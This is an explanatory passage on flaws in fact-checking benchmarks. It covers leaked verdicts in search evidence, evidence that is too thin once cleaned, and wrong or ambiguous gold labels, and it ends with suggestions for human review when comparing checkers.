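A web search for a claim that fact-checkers have already examined often returns their article. A model can then copy the verdict, as in the test by DeVerna and colleagues, where the supplied summaries ended with PolitiFact's ruling. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) proposes that evidence in a test set must be *sufficient* to justify the verdict and *unleaked*, meaning free of information that existed only after somebody had checked the claim.

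They examined MultiFC, a large collection of claims with evidence from Google searches. A program that looked for web addresses of fact-checking sites and for giveaway phrases flagged leaked evidence for 69.7% of 16,244 false or misleading claims. The researchers then checked samples by hand. They confirmed leaks for 97 of 100 flagged claims and found leaks that the program had missed for 32 of 100 unflagged claims. These figures imply that about 77% of the claims had leaked evidence.

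Removing fact-checking sites from the search results is not enough to keep existing verdicts out of the evidence. For the claim that the singer Merle Haggard left his entire estate to an LGBT group, the search returned a Pinterest page that attributed the story to "Fake news reports". Other sites repeat a ruling soon after fact-checkers publish it.

To measure the effect, Glockner and colleagues trained BERT to predict PolitiFact's verdicts from the claim and the search results. It was 59% accurate on claims with leaked evidence and 26% accurate on the others. When they gave BERT only the search results, its accuracy over all the claims only fell from 51.9% to 51.3%. This test is a useful control because a model cannot compare evidence with a claim it was not given. If it does well anyway, the evidence probably contains the ruling.

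Glockner and colleagues did not test prompted models, but a model that can follow instructions can presumably also take its verdict from a passage that says "this story is a hoax". To prevent this, evaluators can remove both fact-checking sites and passages that repeat their rulings from the evidence, then check a sample by hand.

Cleaning the evidence can leave too little to justify the gold label. For example, one false claim was that half a million sharks could be killed to make a COVID-19 vaccine. Before fact-checkers examined it, nobody had reason to publish a denial. They refuted the claim by tracing it to its source and finding that it wrongly assumed the vaccines would contain a substance from shark livers.

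Of 75 false claims that Glockner and colleagues analysed, fact-checkers had refuted only 20 with evidence that directly contradicted the claim. For 49, they had to know what the claimant had relied on. A checker that sees only the claim and clean search results should often answer "not enough information" in such cases, even though the gold label is Refuted.

### Wrong and disputable gold labels

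A correct verdict also means little if the gold label is wrong. Usmanova and colleagues estimated how often this affects scores by sampling 40 errors from their four test sets. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, independently sorted them into genuine model errors, mistakes in the gold label, and cases that depend on how one reads the guidelines. Each judged that 38% were not genuine model errors. They agreed on 72% of the classifications, but the kappa was only moderate, at 0.55.

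Usmanova and colleagues conclude that accuracy differences of less than about five percentage points may reflect label noise. Suppose Checker A beats Checker B by five points on 100 claims, because A alone is scored as right on 15 and B alone on 10. If the gold label is wrong for three of A's 15 claims, and B's verdict on those three was correct, then B actually leads by 13 to 12.

However, five points is a rule of thumb, not derived from a measured error rate. With 40 cases, the true share of disputable errors could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 53%. The sample contains only errors, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a checker earns a point by agreeing with a wrong label. The judges were two models from one company rather than people. Usmanova and colleagues warn against treating the figure as an estimate for whole test sets.

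Many of the disputable cases lie between Refuted and NEI. When the evidence contradicts part of a claim, annotators may differ on whether that is enough to refute it. About 30% of the sampled ClimateFEVER errors involved confusion between these two verdicts, but the sample had only 40 errors across four test sets, so this may be only a few claims. The claim that carbon dioxide levels were higher in some pre-industrial eras had the gold label NEI, but the model answered Refuted, perhaps because it judged the implied argument that today's warming is natural. The guidelines don't specify whether to judge what a claim implies.

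Human review gives a better estimate of how many labels are wrong. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) had four models give verdicts on 1,749 cases from 14 test sets. Where a model disagreed with the gold label and three model judges approved its reasoning, two of the researchers examined the case by hand. Of these 344 cases, 117 had the wrong label (6.7% of all 1,749) and 159 were ambiguous (9.1%).

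Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous cases changed the ranking. The small trained checker MiniCheck dropped from second to fifth of nine, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. MiniCheck's macro-F1 increased from 73.4 to 81.2, but o1's increased more, from 72.7 to 85.4.

The procedure may favour language models, because people reviewed only labels that at least one of four models had disputed, so wrong labels that all four agreed with stayed in the test. To limit this bias, Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking, but other language models may make similar mistakes. The test also had only two labels, supported by the text or not, so it could not measure confusion between Refuted and NEI.

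A researcher comparing two checkers can have people review the claims on which the checkers disagree, without telling them which checker gave which verdict. If the reviewers also look at a random sample of the claims on which both checkers match the gold label, they can catch errors that the checkers share with the annotators. If the ranking changes when the researcher leaves out the ambiguous claims, the test cannot show which checker is better.
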